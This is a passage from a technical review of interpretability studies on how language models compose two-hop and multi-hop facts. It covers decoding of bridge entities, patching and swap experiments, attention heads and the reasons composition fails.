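| Two-hop | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| Three-hop | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| Four-hop | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

This answers the objection about averages well. It also complicates the claim that two-hop questions show no inversion, because the target comes first in more than a third of them. If the sequential account is right and decoding is accurate, this should never happen.

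But decoding errors could have produced some of these cases. One accidental mention in an early layer can make an entity seem to appear too soon, even if every later reading is correct. If the first appearances of both entities were mostly random, the target would come first in about half of the questions. The two-hop figure is below that, and the three-hop figure is close to it. Only the four-hop figure, with a 95% confidence interval from 61.0 to 77.4%, is clearly above it. Random errors that affect both entities equally can't explain that result, but errors that favour the target could.

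Common answers would have this effect. Suppose a text from an early layer has a 5% chance of mentioning the United States regardless of the question. With three texts per layer, the country would appear at least once in the first five layers in about 54% of cases. If long chains end in well-known countries, cities or languages more often than they start with them, the target will seem to appear early. An inversion that grows with the number of hops could then reflect which entities longer chains end in.

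The three-hop results give some reason to suspect this. At the end of the source's name, the target first appears at layer 2.55 in GPT-J and 2.63 in LLaMA 3 8B, before the first bridge in both models. It would be surprising if two such different models found the answer to a three-hop question within three layers, and at almost the same depth. It seems more likely that the same answers were easy to produce by accident in both.

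Liu and colleagues tried to remove accidental readings with their similarity filters. For four-hop questions in LLaMA 3 8B, the inversion survives the strictest global and local versions, which discard 90% of the texts, but becomes smaller:

| | First bridge, end of source's name | Target, last position | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.61 | 4.24 | 1.37 |
| Global filter | 5.93 | 5.76 | 0.17 |
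| Local filter | 5.88 | 5.10 | 0.78 |

After the global filter, the gap is only a sixth of a layer, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. The filters weaken the three-hop inversion more. With the local filter, the target in LLaMA 3 8B moves from layer 4.64 to 7.44, behind the second bridge at 6.68. In GPT-J, either filter puts the target behind the second bridge. Removing suspicious texts therefore weakens the effect wherever the comparison is possible, as one would expect if accidental readings caused part of it. The filters are too imprecise to show how large that part is.

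The within-question figures can't settle this either, because Liu and colleagues don't break them down by filter or by how common the answer is. A more convincing test would add a control with shuffled states and repeat the comparison with rare answers only.

The token position being read may also contribute to the inversion. In Biran and colleagues' prompts, the description of the bridge entity ends with the source's name, but MQuAKE's wordings vary. If a question refers to "Imagine's performer", the model hasn't yet processed "performer" when it reaches the end of "Imagine", and may not represent Lennon until one or two tokens later. Patchscopes applied at the end of the source's name would then miss the bridge entity's first appearance, and the target would seem to come too early.

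### Do early answers affect the output?

Even if LLaMA 3 8B represents some answers by layer 4, it might not use them. Liu and colleagues tested this by running a question normally but replacing one hidden state with the corresponding state from a run where they had added noise to the source entity. If the probability of the right answer falls, the original state carried information that helped the model produce that answer.

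In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens had a larger effect than replacing them at the source's name, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In LLaMA 3 8B, the effect at the last tokens was much weaker than at the source's name. These results fit poorly with the recall-and-extract account, because LLaMA 3 8B has the clearest inversion but depends less on early states at the end of the question than GPT-J, whose first bridge always precedes the target on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models rely more on direct recall. If they are right, the layer at which an answer becomes decodable is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. The GPT-J result shows only that these early states contain useful information about the source entity, which need not be the answer.

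A newer experiment points to a later second hop. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) blocked all attention to the bridge position from a given layer upwards and found the lowest starting layer at which each model kept at least 90% of its correct answers. This was layer 18 of 32 in LLaMA 3 8B and layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. If LLaMA 3 8B had usually computed its answer by layer 4 or 5, blocking attention from layer 10, for example, should have done little harm. Shi also found that inserting a representation of the bridge entity helps in the early to middle layers but not in late ones. However, these experiments use two hops, and the inversion is clearest with four.

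### Do longer chains use more layers?

If a model resolves hops one after another, longer chains should make it use later layers more. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this prediction on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. They skipped one layer at a time, measured how much this changed the computation at later tokens, and combined the results into a depth score, which is higher when late layers matter more. On MQuAKE, the score didn't rise with the number of hops. This result fits easily with recall-and-extract, since retrieving many facts at once doesn't take more layers for longer chains.

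The result doesn't rule out sequential look-ups, though. Csordás and colleagues used 20 random questions for each number of hops, and we wouldn't expect a model that fails to chain the facts to use more layers. The score also averages over the whole network, so it could miss a look-up that happens a few layers later. In small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics, later steps did use more depth, which is consistent with Yao and colleagues' findings.

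*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled task, in which the model reads a short family story and must work out how two people are related through a chain of two to ten relationships. The answer is always a single token. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, correct answers began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, and fine-tuning on the task made the adaptive use of depth clearer. Because the stories supply all the facts, these results are evidence about how models combine relationships and don't show whether models recall stored facts in sequence.

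### What each account explains

The sequential account explains why, on two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears before the target on average in all six of Biran and colleagues' models and both of Liu and colleagues'. It also explains the ordered effects in Yao and colleagues' trained models and why inserting a bridge entity in a late layer doesn't help. It can't explain correct answers from models that lack one of the facts. It also can't explain the four-hop inversion, unless the inversion comes from decoding errors.

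Recall-and-extract can explain all of these observations, but partly because it allows almost any order. If the bridge entity appears first, the explanation is that the hop-by-hop route was more probable, and if the target appears first, the explanation is that direct recall was more probable. To make the account easier to test, its proponents would have to predict which questions favour each route.

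The training data offers one way to test whether direct recall or decoding errors cause the inversion. Ju and colleagues found that the source and answer of many MQuAKE questions appear together in Wikipedia, and Liu and colleagues didn't remove such questions from their Correct group. Biran and colleagues did try to filter out shortcuts. If direct recall causes the inversion, the inversion should be common when the source and answer often appear together and rare when they never do. If it is equally common in both cases, decoding errors become the more likely explanation.

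## Whether the decoded bridge entity is used to reach the answer

If a decoder finds John Lennon in the hidden states before the model answers "Yoko Ono", it is tempting to conclude that the model went from the song to Lennon and from Lennon to his wife. But that conclusion combines three claims, and decoding supports only the first:

- John Lennon is decodable from a hidden state.
- The representation of Lennon affects the answer, so the model becomes less likely to say "Yoko Ono" if researchers disturb it.
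- The model computes the answer from this representation, so it names another performer's spouse if researchers put that performer in Lennon's place.

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a model can complete a task without using a relevant concept that is decodable from its hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language. The Jacobian lens, which finds words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task tested. They then swapped the representation of Spanish for that of French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the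 model relied on the decodable language name to answer questions about the language but hardly at all to write in it.

A researcher who knows only whether the bridge entity is decodable and whether the answer is right therefore can't tell how the model reached the answer:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge decodable | Fits a two-hop computation, but the model may have represented the bridge and still taken a shortcut | Suggests that the problem came after the first hop, unless the reading is false or the model doesn't know the second fact |
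| Bridge not decodable | Fits a shortcut, but the decoder may have missed the bridge | Fits a failed first hop, but the decoder may have missed a bridge that the model then failed to use |

Models often answer correctly even when the bridge entity can't be decoded. In the six models Biran and colleagues tested, Patchscopes failed to decode the bridge entity at the first-hop position in 25 to 54% of correctly answered questions. Some of these cases may be due to shortcuts, and others to decoder failures.

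### Replacing the bridge entity

The best test of the third claim is to replace the bridge entity and predict the new answer. For example, researchers could run a model on "The spouse of the performer of Halo is", where the bridge entity is Beyoncé, and save the hidden state at "Halo". They would then run the Imagine question, replacing the hidden state at "Imagine" with the saved one. If the model computes its answer from the bridge entity, it should now output "Jay-Z". If it outputs "Paul McCartney", the patch has disrupted something the answer depends on, but the result doesn't show what.

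Even "Jay-Z" isn't conclusive. A hidden state contains much more than one name, and the words "The spouse of" come before "Halo", so the model may already have retrieved Jay-Z there. In that case, the patch would carry the answer itself into the Imagine run. Several controls help with this and other problems:

- Take the donor state from a different question, such as "The birthplace of the performer of Halo is". The model has less reason to retrieve Jay-Z there, although Geva and colleagues found that models retrieve many attributes of a subject regardless of the question.
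- Make the same replacement in several questions. With Beyoncé in Lennon's place, a question about the performer's birthplace should produce "Houston".
- Use a donor with the same bridge entity, such as "Jealous Guy", another Lennon song. If the answer is no longer "Yoko Ono", the patch changes more than the bridge entity.
- Insert an unrelated vector of the same size, which should not make "Jay-Z" more likely.
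- Check that the model can complete "The spouse of Beyoncé is", because otherwise it can't give the predicted answer.

### Testing each hop separately

In their first 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues didn't replace the bridge entity. They tested whether the model recalls it, and then whether stronger recall brings the answer closer to what the model says about that entity directly. They used TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 prompts of 52 types, and three LLaMA 2 models. Their measure of recall, the entity recall score, is

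EntRec(ℓ) = log p(first token of e2 | h(t1, ℓ))

This score is the logit lens reading at the first-hop position t1. For the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", it is the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" after layer ℓ.

The test of the first hop compares this prompt with two altered versions, one that changes the source, for example to "the singer of 'Thriller'", and one that changes the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The first hop counts as a success if the score for Stevie Wonder is higher with the original prompt than with the altered one, which would happen about half the time by chance. A model that only associates the song's title with Stevie Wonder could pass when the source changes. It should pass less often when the relation changes, although the word "singer" might make any singer's name more likely than "plagiarist"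 does.

To test the second hop, they moved the hidden state a small distance in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

h′ = h + α ∇EntRec(h)

They then checked whether the model's prediction for the two-hop prompt became more like its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p2 and p1 are the probability distributions over the next token for these two prompts, the similarity is

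consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2)

where H is the cross-entropy, which is lower when one distribution predicts the other well. The second hop counts as a success if consistency starts to rise as α increases from zero. This works even if the model has the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother, because the test compares the model's answers with each other and not with a list of correct ones. A model with random weights succeeded about half the time.

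The table shows the highest success rate in any layer.

| | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 13B | LLaMA 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changed source | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changed relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence is stronger for the first hop, especially in the largest model. If a model always passes when it performs a hop and passes half the time when it doesn't, the 70B model's pass rates of 78% and 61% would mean that it performs the first hop for 56% of the prompts and the second for only 22%. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Press and colleagues' compositionality gap didn't shrink as models grew.

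Results varied widely by question type. With a changed source, the 70B model's first-hop rate exceeded 80% for 34 of the 52 types, but its second-hop rate exceeded 80% for only five. All three models exceeded 80% on the second hop for questions about the founder of a person's university and the president of a country identified by its anthem. The anthem result is less certain because it comes from only 38 prompts and uses the best of many layers.

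Yang and colleagues also counted how often both tests succeeded on the same prompt. For the 7B model, the highest rate was 46% with a changed source and 38% with a changed relation, compared with 25% by chance. These are about the rates you would expect if the two tests succeeded independently, since 71% × 64% is 45% and 63% × 64% is 40%, so the combined figures add little evidence that the model connects the two hops.

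In the 7B model, the first-hop rate with a changed source peaks after the last layer, where no later computation can use the state. The second-hop rate peaks one layer earlier, leaving only one layer to get from Stevie Wonder to his mother. The peak for a changed relation, at layer 20, leaves more layers for later computation.

The second-hop test counts any rise in consistency as a success. It could also succeed without the model looking up Stevie Wonder's mother, because a stronger representation of him could make the output more like any text about him. Comparing the two-hop prediction with the prediction for "The father of Stevie Wonder is" would help rule this out. However, Yang and colleagues changed only one layer at a time and looked for only one route, so they may have missed real second hops. Their results are moderate evidence that the bridge entity affects the answer, but weak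 evidence that the model computes the answer from it.

### Swaps in large pretrained models

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that replacing the bridge entity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku can change its answer to match. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the internal features that represent Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model did not use its representation of Texas to reach the original answer.

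Gurnee and colleagues did the same kind of swap with the Jacobian lens, which assigns each vocabulary token a direction in the hidden state. Let v(s) be the direction for "spider" and v(t) the direction for "ant", and let c(s) and c(t) be the amounts of each in the state. The swap exchanges these amounts and leaves the rest of the state unchanged:

h′ = h + (c(t) − c(s)) v(s) + (c(s) − c(t)) v(t)

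They applied it at every token position of "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

They then tested 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the bridge in each with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer predicted from the new bridge ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is much stronger evidence than a small rise in consistency, because the new answer has to rank above every other token in the vocabulary.

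The swap could still work by adding part of the answer itself, if the direction for "ant" happens to include some of the direction for "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, at different depths. If the bridge swap worked only by adding the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the bridge swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network.

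Another experiment shows why a probe can decode a bridge entity from information the model barely uses. For 90 two-hop prompts, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each bridge entity without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the same entity in different ways. They split this direction into a part that a few lens directions can reproduce and a remainder:

| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
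|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two names | 60% |
| Part of the averaged direction that the lens can reproduce | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The part the lens can reproduce accounts for only about 10 to 15% of the variance in the averaged direction, but it produces most of the effect. A probe trained on the whole hidden state could accurately identify the bridge entity while relying mainly on the rest.

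Gurnee and colleagues also made the same replacement in different questions that name the entity. When they replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But across 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, the predicted answer ranked first in only 76, or in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, and they failed mostly where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

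Some failures may therefore happen because a single token's direction captures too little of the concept. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, found some support for this when they adapted the Jacobian lens to models that process images as well as text. They could redirect the models' answers to multi-step visual questions, and the effect generally grew when they represented a concept with the directions of several related tokens instead of its name alone.

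### A bridge that stays decodable after it stops mattering

A model that reasons in several latent steps makes it possible to see when a bridge representation affects the answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer transformer to produce six vectors between the question and the answer, in place of a written chain of thought. Its two-hop questions were arithmetic and started from three numbers, x1, x2 and x3:

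- bridge = x1 × x2 + 1 (mod 50)
- answer = bridge × x3 + 1 (mod 50)

For 3, 4 and 5, the bridge is 13 and the answer is 66 − 50 = 16. The logit lens could decode the bridge at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 36% and 71%.

Liang and Pan then took pairs of questions with the same last number but different bridges. For example, the numbers 2, 8 and 5 have a bridge of 17 and an answer of 36. They replaced the first question's state at one position with the second's and checked whether the model gave the second question's answer.

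A separate test blocked the answer position from attending to the latent steps and the markers before and after them, leaving one position unblocked at a time. With all of these positions blocked, the model got only 3.8% of the questions right.

| Position | Answer follows the donor after a swap | Accuracy when only this position stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Marker before the latent steps | 90.1% | 4.9% |
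| Step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | 0% | 28% |

The bridge is still decodable at step 5, but replacing the state there almost never produces the donor's answer. However, when the attention test leaves only step 5 available, the model still gets nearly half of the questions right. The step therefore contains usable information about the bridge, but the model rarely needs it because it can get the same information from earlier steps.

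The marker before the latent steps shows the opposite pattern. Replacing its state usually changes the answer to the donor's, but the model answers poorly when the answer position can read only the marker. The marker seems to matter because the latent steps use it. A swap therefore measures how much the answer depends on a state in the normal run, including through its effects on later states, whereas blocking everything else measures whether that state alone is enough to produce the answer.

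The model is tiny and does modular arithmetic, so these percentages don't apply to factual questions in large language models. But they show that a bridge can remain easy to decode long after changing it has stopped affecting the answer.

### Attention heads that carry the bridge entity

If a model uses the bridge entity, it has to move it to the position where the answer appears. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) looks for the attention heads that do this in Gemma 2 27B. In prompts such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," the model has to infer from the earlier pairs that it should give the capital of the country Oshawa is in. The bridge entity is Canada, which the prompt never names.

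The researchers patched the output of a few heads at the last position, using a donor prompt about a different country and a different type of fact. For example, the donor might be a question about the calling code of the country where a Swiss university is located, while the original is a question about a capital. If the heads carry the bridge entity, the patched model should answer "Bern". The test is demanding because "Bern" answers neither prompt, so the patch can't simply have copied it.

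One pair of heads in layer 24 had an especially strong effect. Patching this pair from prompts about calling codes for universities into prompts about capitals for cities moved the predicted answer into the top ten in at least 73% of cases and to first place in more than 40%. Without the patch, that answer typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, distinguish between types of answer, such as capitals and calling codes. The MLPs at the last position had weaker effects and played little part in identifying the country.

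These results are for prompts with 20 example pairs. With only two pairs, the output of the same heads still differed noticeably between countries, but patching it had much less effect. The model seems to need fewer examples to represent the country than to use it. The smaller Gemma 2 2B had a weak and noisy version of the same mechanism.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, searched for such heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using two-hop questions in five languages. They estimated how important each head is for the first hop (FH), the second hop alone (SH) and the full two-hop question (TH), and put the estimates on a common scale z:

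score = z(FH) + z(TH) − z(SH)

A head scores highly if it matters when the model has to infer the bridge entity but not when the prompt supplies it. Kim and colleagues kept the heads that scored well in all five languages and whose removal made correct answers less likely. This left 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads and 42 of Qwen's. They also found smaller groups of heads specific to individual languages.

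Disabling the shared heads together raised the negative log-likelihood of the right answer by 0.84 to 2.07, which was 39 to 89 times the effect of disabling random heads in the same layers. The largest increase, for Llama in Korean, corresponds to the answer's probability falling from about 49% to 6%. Kim and colleagues had already selected the shared heads for making answers worse when disabled, so some of the gap over random heads is expected. Heads that matter equally for single-hop questions would be a better comparison.

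A test on failed questions gives more independent evidence. Kim and colleagues doubled the output of the shared heads on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected 37 to 52% of Llama's failures and 12 to 35% of Qwen's, depending on the language. Doubling the output of random heads corrected an average of 10.2% for Llama and 5.4% for Qwen.

It is less clear that these heads carry the bridge entity. Kim and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for it only for the language-specific heads, and counted a single successful reading as enough. They also decoded the hidden state of the whole layer, so a success doesn't show that the entity came from the head in question. Disabling or amplifying the heads shows that they affect the answer. To show that they carry the bridge entity, Kim and colleagues would have to replace the heads' output with output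 from a question about a different bridge entity and get the answer that fits that entity, as in the Gemma experiment.

### Right answers that don't depend on the bridge entity

A model can use the bridge entity without needing it. In Anthropic's Dallas example, the researchers found a direct link from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports right answers to two-hop questions even after first-hop knowledge was removed. These results show that a model can answer without the first hop in these cases, but not that it does not use the first hop when it is available.

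Models can also compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer of a language model and found that a later layer partly made up for the loss. If something similar happens when researchers remove the representation of John Lennon from a hidden state, the model may still reach "Yoko Ono" through a computation that contributed little in the normal run. Researchers who see the same answer would then underestimate how much the model relied on that representation in the normal run.

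The bridge entity's full identity may not be necessary. In Liang and Pan's arithmetic task, if the next multiplier is 25, the product modulo 50 is 25 for an odd bridge and 0 for an even one, so whether the bridge is odd or even is enough to determine the answer. Liang and Pan found that on chains of four or more hops, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably decodable, which they attribute to multiplications that discard earlier information. Similarly, for factual questions, a model may need only the approximate region to name the continent of a city's country.

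Parallel routes also make the success rate of a swap hard to interpret. If a model links "Imagine" to Yoko Ono both directly and through Lennon, replacing Lennon with Beyoncé adds support for "Jay-Z" but leaves the direct support for "Yoko Ono", and the model gives whichever answer has more support. A failed swap therefore doesn't prove that the model ignored the bridge entity, and a strong enough swap might override a shortcut that produced the original answer. So Gurnee and colleagues' 70% success rate isn't an estimate of how many questions the model normally answers through the bridge.

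Patches can also put a model into a state that it would never reach by reading text. After the spider swap, the prompt still describes an animal that spins webs, but the hidden states represent an ant. The model may fail because of this conflict, or its response may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Kim and colleagues tried to limit this problem by replacing a head's output with its average over other prompts. They note that setting the output to zero produces states outside the model's normal range and can trigger backup mechanisms.

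Removing Lennon without inserting anyone else is a useful comparison. If this barely lowers the probability of "Yoko Ono", but inserting Beyoncé produces "Jay-Z", the model can use a bridge entity that researchers supply. However, it either reached its original answer without using Lennon or compensated for his removal.

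## Why composition fails when the model knows both facts

Large models can compute an answer from the bridge entity, but they still sometimes fail to combine the two facts. There are three main explanations. The representation of John Lennon may form too late for the model to look up his wife. It may form in time, but in a way that the layers responsible for the second hop can't use. Or the model may retrieve Yoko Ono but output another answer that has more support.

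### The bridge entity appears too late

Biran and colleagues proposed the first explanation, late resolution. According to this explanation, the second hop needs layers that store facts about Lennon, but many of these come early in the network and Lennon appears in the hidden states only after them when composition fails, so the remaining layers can't supply "Yoko Ono".

If this is right, the bridge entity should become decodable later in failed compositions than in correct answers. Biran and colleagues compared the two groups with Patchscopes at the first-hop position:

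| | Bridge found, correct | Bridge found, failed | Mean first layer, correct | Mean first layer, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

LLaMA 3 8B fits the prediction best, with a delay of three layers in a 32-layer network. The delay is smaller in LLaMA 3 70B and Pythia 12B, and negligible in LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge entity appears slightly earlier when the model fails.

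LLaMA 2 13B is the hardest case for the explanation that the bridge entity appears too late. Patchscopes finds the bridge entity about as often and as early in the model's 413 failed compositions as in its correct answers, so a late bridge entity can't be the reason they fail. But Patchscopes finds the target at the last position in only 33% of the failures, compared with 71% of the correct answers, so something seems to go wrong after the first hop.

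Even when there is a delay, it may not cause the failure. A model may recognize a famous performer in an earlier layer than an obscure one, and may also recall the famous performer's spouse more reliably. Late resolution and failure would then occur together because both are more common with obscure entities. The averages also exclude every question where Patchscopes never found the bridge, which is more than half of the questions for LLaMA 3 8B.

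Biran and colleagues also measured when information from the first-hop position first reaches the last position. In LLaMA 3 8B's correct answers, the first sign of this transfer comes, on average, shortly after the bridge entity becomes decodable. In failed compositions the order reverses, with transfer first appearing at layer 7.45 and the bridge entity becoming decodable at layer 11.9. The last position may therefore be using information about "the performer of Imagine" before the model has identified the performer. LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 70B show the same reversal, but the other three models don't.

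The way transfer was measured may explain part of this reversal. One sign of transfer was that blocking attention between the two positions changed the output. For correct answers, a change counted only if the answer became wrong, but for failed compositions, any change in the generated text counted. This looser criterion could detect transfer in earlier layers for failed compositions even if the model moved information at the same point in both groups.

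Better evidence comes from experiments that change when or where information is available. Biran and colleagues put hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, which corrected some failures in every model. Shi tested AlphaEdit, which writes a new fact into early MLP layers at the subject's name. When the edit changed the first fact in a chain, whose subject the question names, the three models tested answered 30 to 58% of the two-hop questions correctly. When the edit changed only the second fact, whose subject is the unnamed bridge entity, they answered 6 to 12% correctly. A fact written into early layers was therefore of little use for the second hop, as expected if the model identifies the bridge entity only in later layers.

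The strongest objection to late resolution as an explanation is Hochman and colleagues' finding that later layers can often retrieve the same fact. If those layers worked normally during a two-hop question, a delay of three layers should rarely matter. A defender of the explanation has to show why the model doesn't use the later layers. One possible reason is that the hidden state reaching them doesn't represent Lennon in the form needed for retrieval.

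### The bridge entity appears in the wrong form

The second explanation is that a hidden state can lead a model to say "John Lennon" without enabling it to look up facts about him. On this account, the layers performing the second hop respond only to some representations of Lennon, and learning the two facts separately doesn't guarantee that the model produces one of them. Lennon is the output in one fact and the input in the other, and nothing in the training task requires the model to represent him the same way in both. The second hop can therefore fail even if Lennon is decodable in time.

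Most of the evidence comes from small transformers trained on invented facts, because experimenters can then control which facts the model sees together. Wang and colleagues provided the usual setup in 2024. They trained a transformer until it showed grokking, meaning it began to answer new questions correctly long after it had memorized the training examples. Biran and colleagues report that the resulting model resolved the two hops in sequence, much like the large models they studied. Later researchers used the same setup to find out why this ability doesn't extend to every pair of facts.

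Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested whether a model treats a bridge entity as the same thing when it is an output and when it is an input. They trained a GPT-2 model on first-hop and second-hop facts but no two-hop questions. In terms of the running example, they then did the following:

1. Run the model on "Imagine, performer" and save the hidden state that leads it to output "John Lennon".
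2. Run it on "John Lennon, spouse", but replace the state at "John Lennon" with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model still outputs "Yoko Ono".

It never did for combinations it had not seen in training, whichever layer the state came from. Late resolution can't explain this, because the patch puts the representation where the model normally processes Lennon's name.

Lin and colleagues then added training examples in which the model had to repeat a bridge entity, such as "John Lennon" followed by "John Lennon". They call these examples the identity bridge. With them, the model could answer two-hop questions it had never seen. When they kept the examples for only some bridge entities, accuracy closely followed the share of entities that had examples.

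The success is less complete than it first looks. With a single first-hop relation, models built like LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma reached nearly 100%, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine. Lin and colleagues also found that the model needn't perform two look-ups at all. They showed this with a one-layer model that adds up a score for each possible answer from every word in the prompt:

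score(answer) = W(source, answer) + W(relation 1, answer) + W(relation 2, answer)

This model cannot find Lennon first and then use him to find Ono, but its training still links Imagine to Ono. Lennon's row in the matrix W must have high scores for "John Lennon", because of the repetition example, and for "Yoko Ono", because of the spouse fact. Imagine's row must have a high score for "John Lennon". Training favours a matrix whose rows share patterns (formally, one with a small nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values). The solution with the smallest norm gives Imagine's row much the same pattern as Lennon's, including the high score for Ono. The relations mainly determine whether the answer comes from the group of performers or the group of spouses.

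Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut, and they found similar score patterns in GPT-2. Their patching test is good evidence that a mismatch can block composition, but it doesn't show that a matching representation leads to a second look-up. Studies that rule out shortcuts by searching the training text for the source and target together would miss this one, because the model linked the two although no training example contained both.

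Lin and colleagues think pretrained language models get some of the same benefit from training on a great deal of text that repeats names. The mismatch in their small model may therefore be much weaker in a large one.

### Second facts that the upper layers never learned

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* looks more closely at which combinations fail. Its main model has eight layers and learned 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. For 38,000 of these facts, training also included two-hop questions built from them, 273,600 in total. The model saw the other 2,000 facts only on their own. This gives four kinds of new two-hop question, depending on whether each fact had been part of a composition during training:

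| Test set | First fact used in compositions | Second fact used in compositions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| OI | No | Yes | Over 80% |
| IO | Yes | No | Near 0% |
| OO | No | No | Near 0% |

The model knew every fact, so missing knowledge can't explain the pattern. It could usually combine a second fact with a new first fact if its training had included other compositions that used that second fact, but otherwise it almost always failed.

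To find out why, the researchers first tested whether the model represents a bridge entity the same way across facts. They replaced the bridge's state after layer 5 with a state for the same entity from a different fact. In the running example, they would replace the Lennon of "Imagine, performer" with the Lennon of "Jealous Guy, performer". If the representations match, the answer should still be "Yoko Ono". They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question that has a different answer, so that the model couldn't rely on an answer already present there.

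At first, these replacements mostly failed. They began to work for facts used in compositions at about the time the model learned to answer II questions, and for the other facts later, as accuracy on OI questions rose. Random noise in the same place made the model fail. The first hop therefore comes to represent the bridge consistently for both kinds of fact, so the problem with IO and OO questions must lie in the second hop.

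The next experiment measured how much work the upper layers do. The researchers fitted a matrix A that predicts the final hidden state from the state after an earlier layer ℓ:

h(final) ≈ A · h(ℓ)

For single-hop questions, this prediction was almost perfect from layer 5 on, which suggests that the lower layers had already retrieved the answer and the upper layers only converted it into an output. For two-hop questions, the prediction from layer 5 was much worse, as expected if the upper layers still had to retrieve the answer.

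Blocking attention gave the same result. Blocking attention to the subject in layers 6 to 8 barely affected single-hop answers, but blocking attention to the bridge entity in those layers reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero. Training the model on a fact alone therefore stores it in the lower layers, while using it as a second hop requires it to be stored in the upper layers.

To test this diagnosis, the researchers trained only layers 6 to 8 on the 2,000 neglected facts. These layers received hidden states for an entity and a relation, as they would appear in a two-hop question, rather than words. Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially without any new two-hop examples. This is strong evidence that the model had failed on these questions because its upper layers had not learned the facts.

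The paper describes the problem as a mismatch, but most of its results also support late resolution. The model finds the bridge entity by layer 5, the layers above lack the second fact, and adding that fact to them solves the problem. The form of the representation also seems to matter. The state for the bridge after layer 5 has a cosine similarity of about zero to the state after layer 1 from a prompt that names the same entity. So moving the later state down to the layers that store the fact might not be enough, although low similarity doesn't prove that those layers couldn't use it.

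The closest comparison in large models comes from Balesni and colleagues, who tested Llama 3 8B with invented facts. The model failed when both facts were invented, as in the OO test, but sometimes succeeded when only the first was, as in the OI test. In the latter case, it had learned the second fact during its original training, where it may also have learned to combine that fact with others.

The missing case is IO, in which the first fact is familiar and the second is new. Shi's results seem to contradict the prediction that a model will fail here. After ordinary fine-tuning on a changed fact, models got 81 to 89% of two-hop questions right when the answer was the newly taught word. But they kept only 26 to 42% of their correct answers about other subjects with the same relation. A model that has learned to say "Japan" whenever a question concerns citizenship could score well without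 composing anything, so the high accuracy doesn't show whether the models combined the two facts.

### New facts that a model can state but not use

Shi's main experiments concern the opposite case, where fine-tuning changes the first fact and the model has to combine it with a fact it already knew. Suppose a model learns that a woman is now a citizen of Japan and then has to name her country's head of state. The model must use Japan as a bridge entity without naming it.

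After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B recalled 97 to 100% of the new facts and knew 86 to 91% of the second facts. But they correctly answered only 30% of 213 two-hop questions combining the two, compared with 51 to 54% for the original versions before fine-tuning. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, reached 38%. Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan" without changing how it represents "her country" in the middle of the network.

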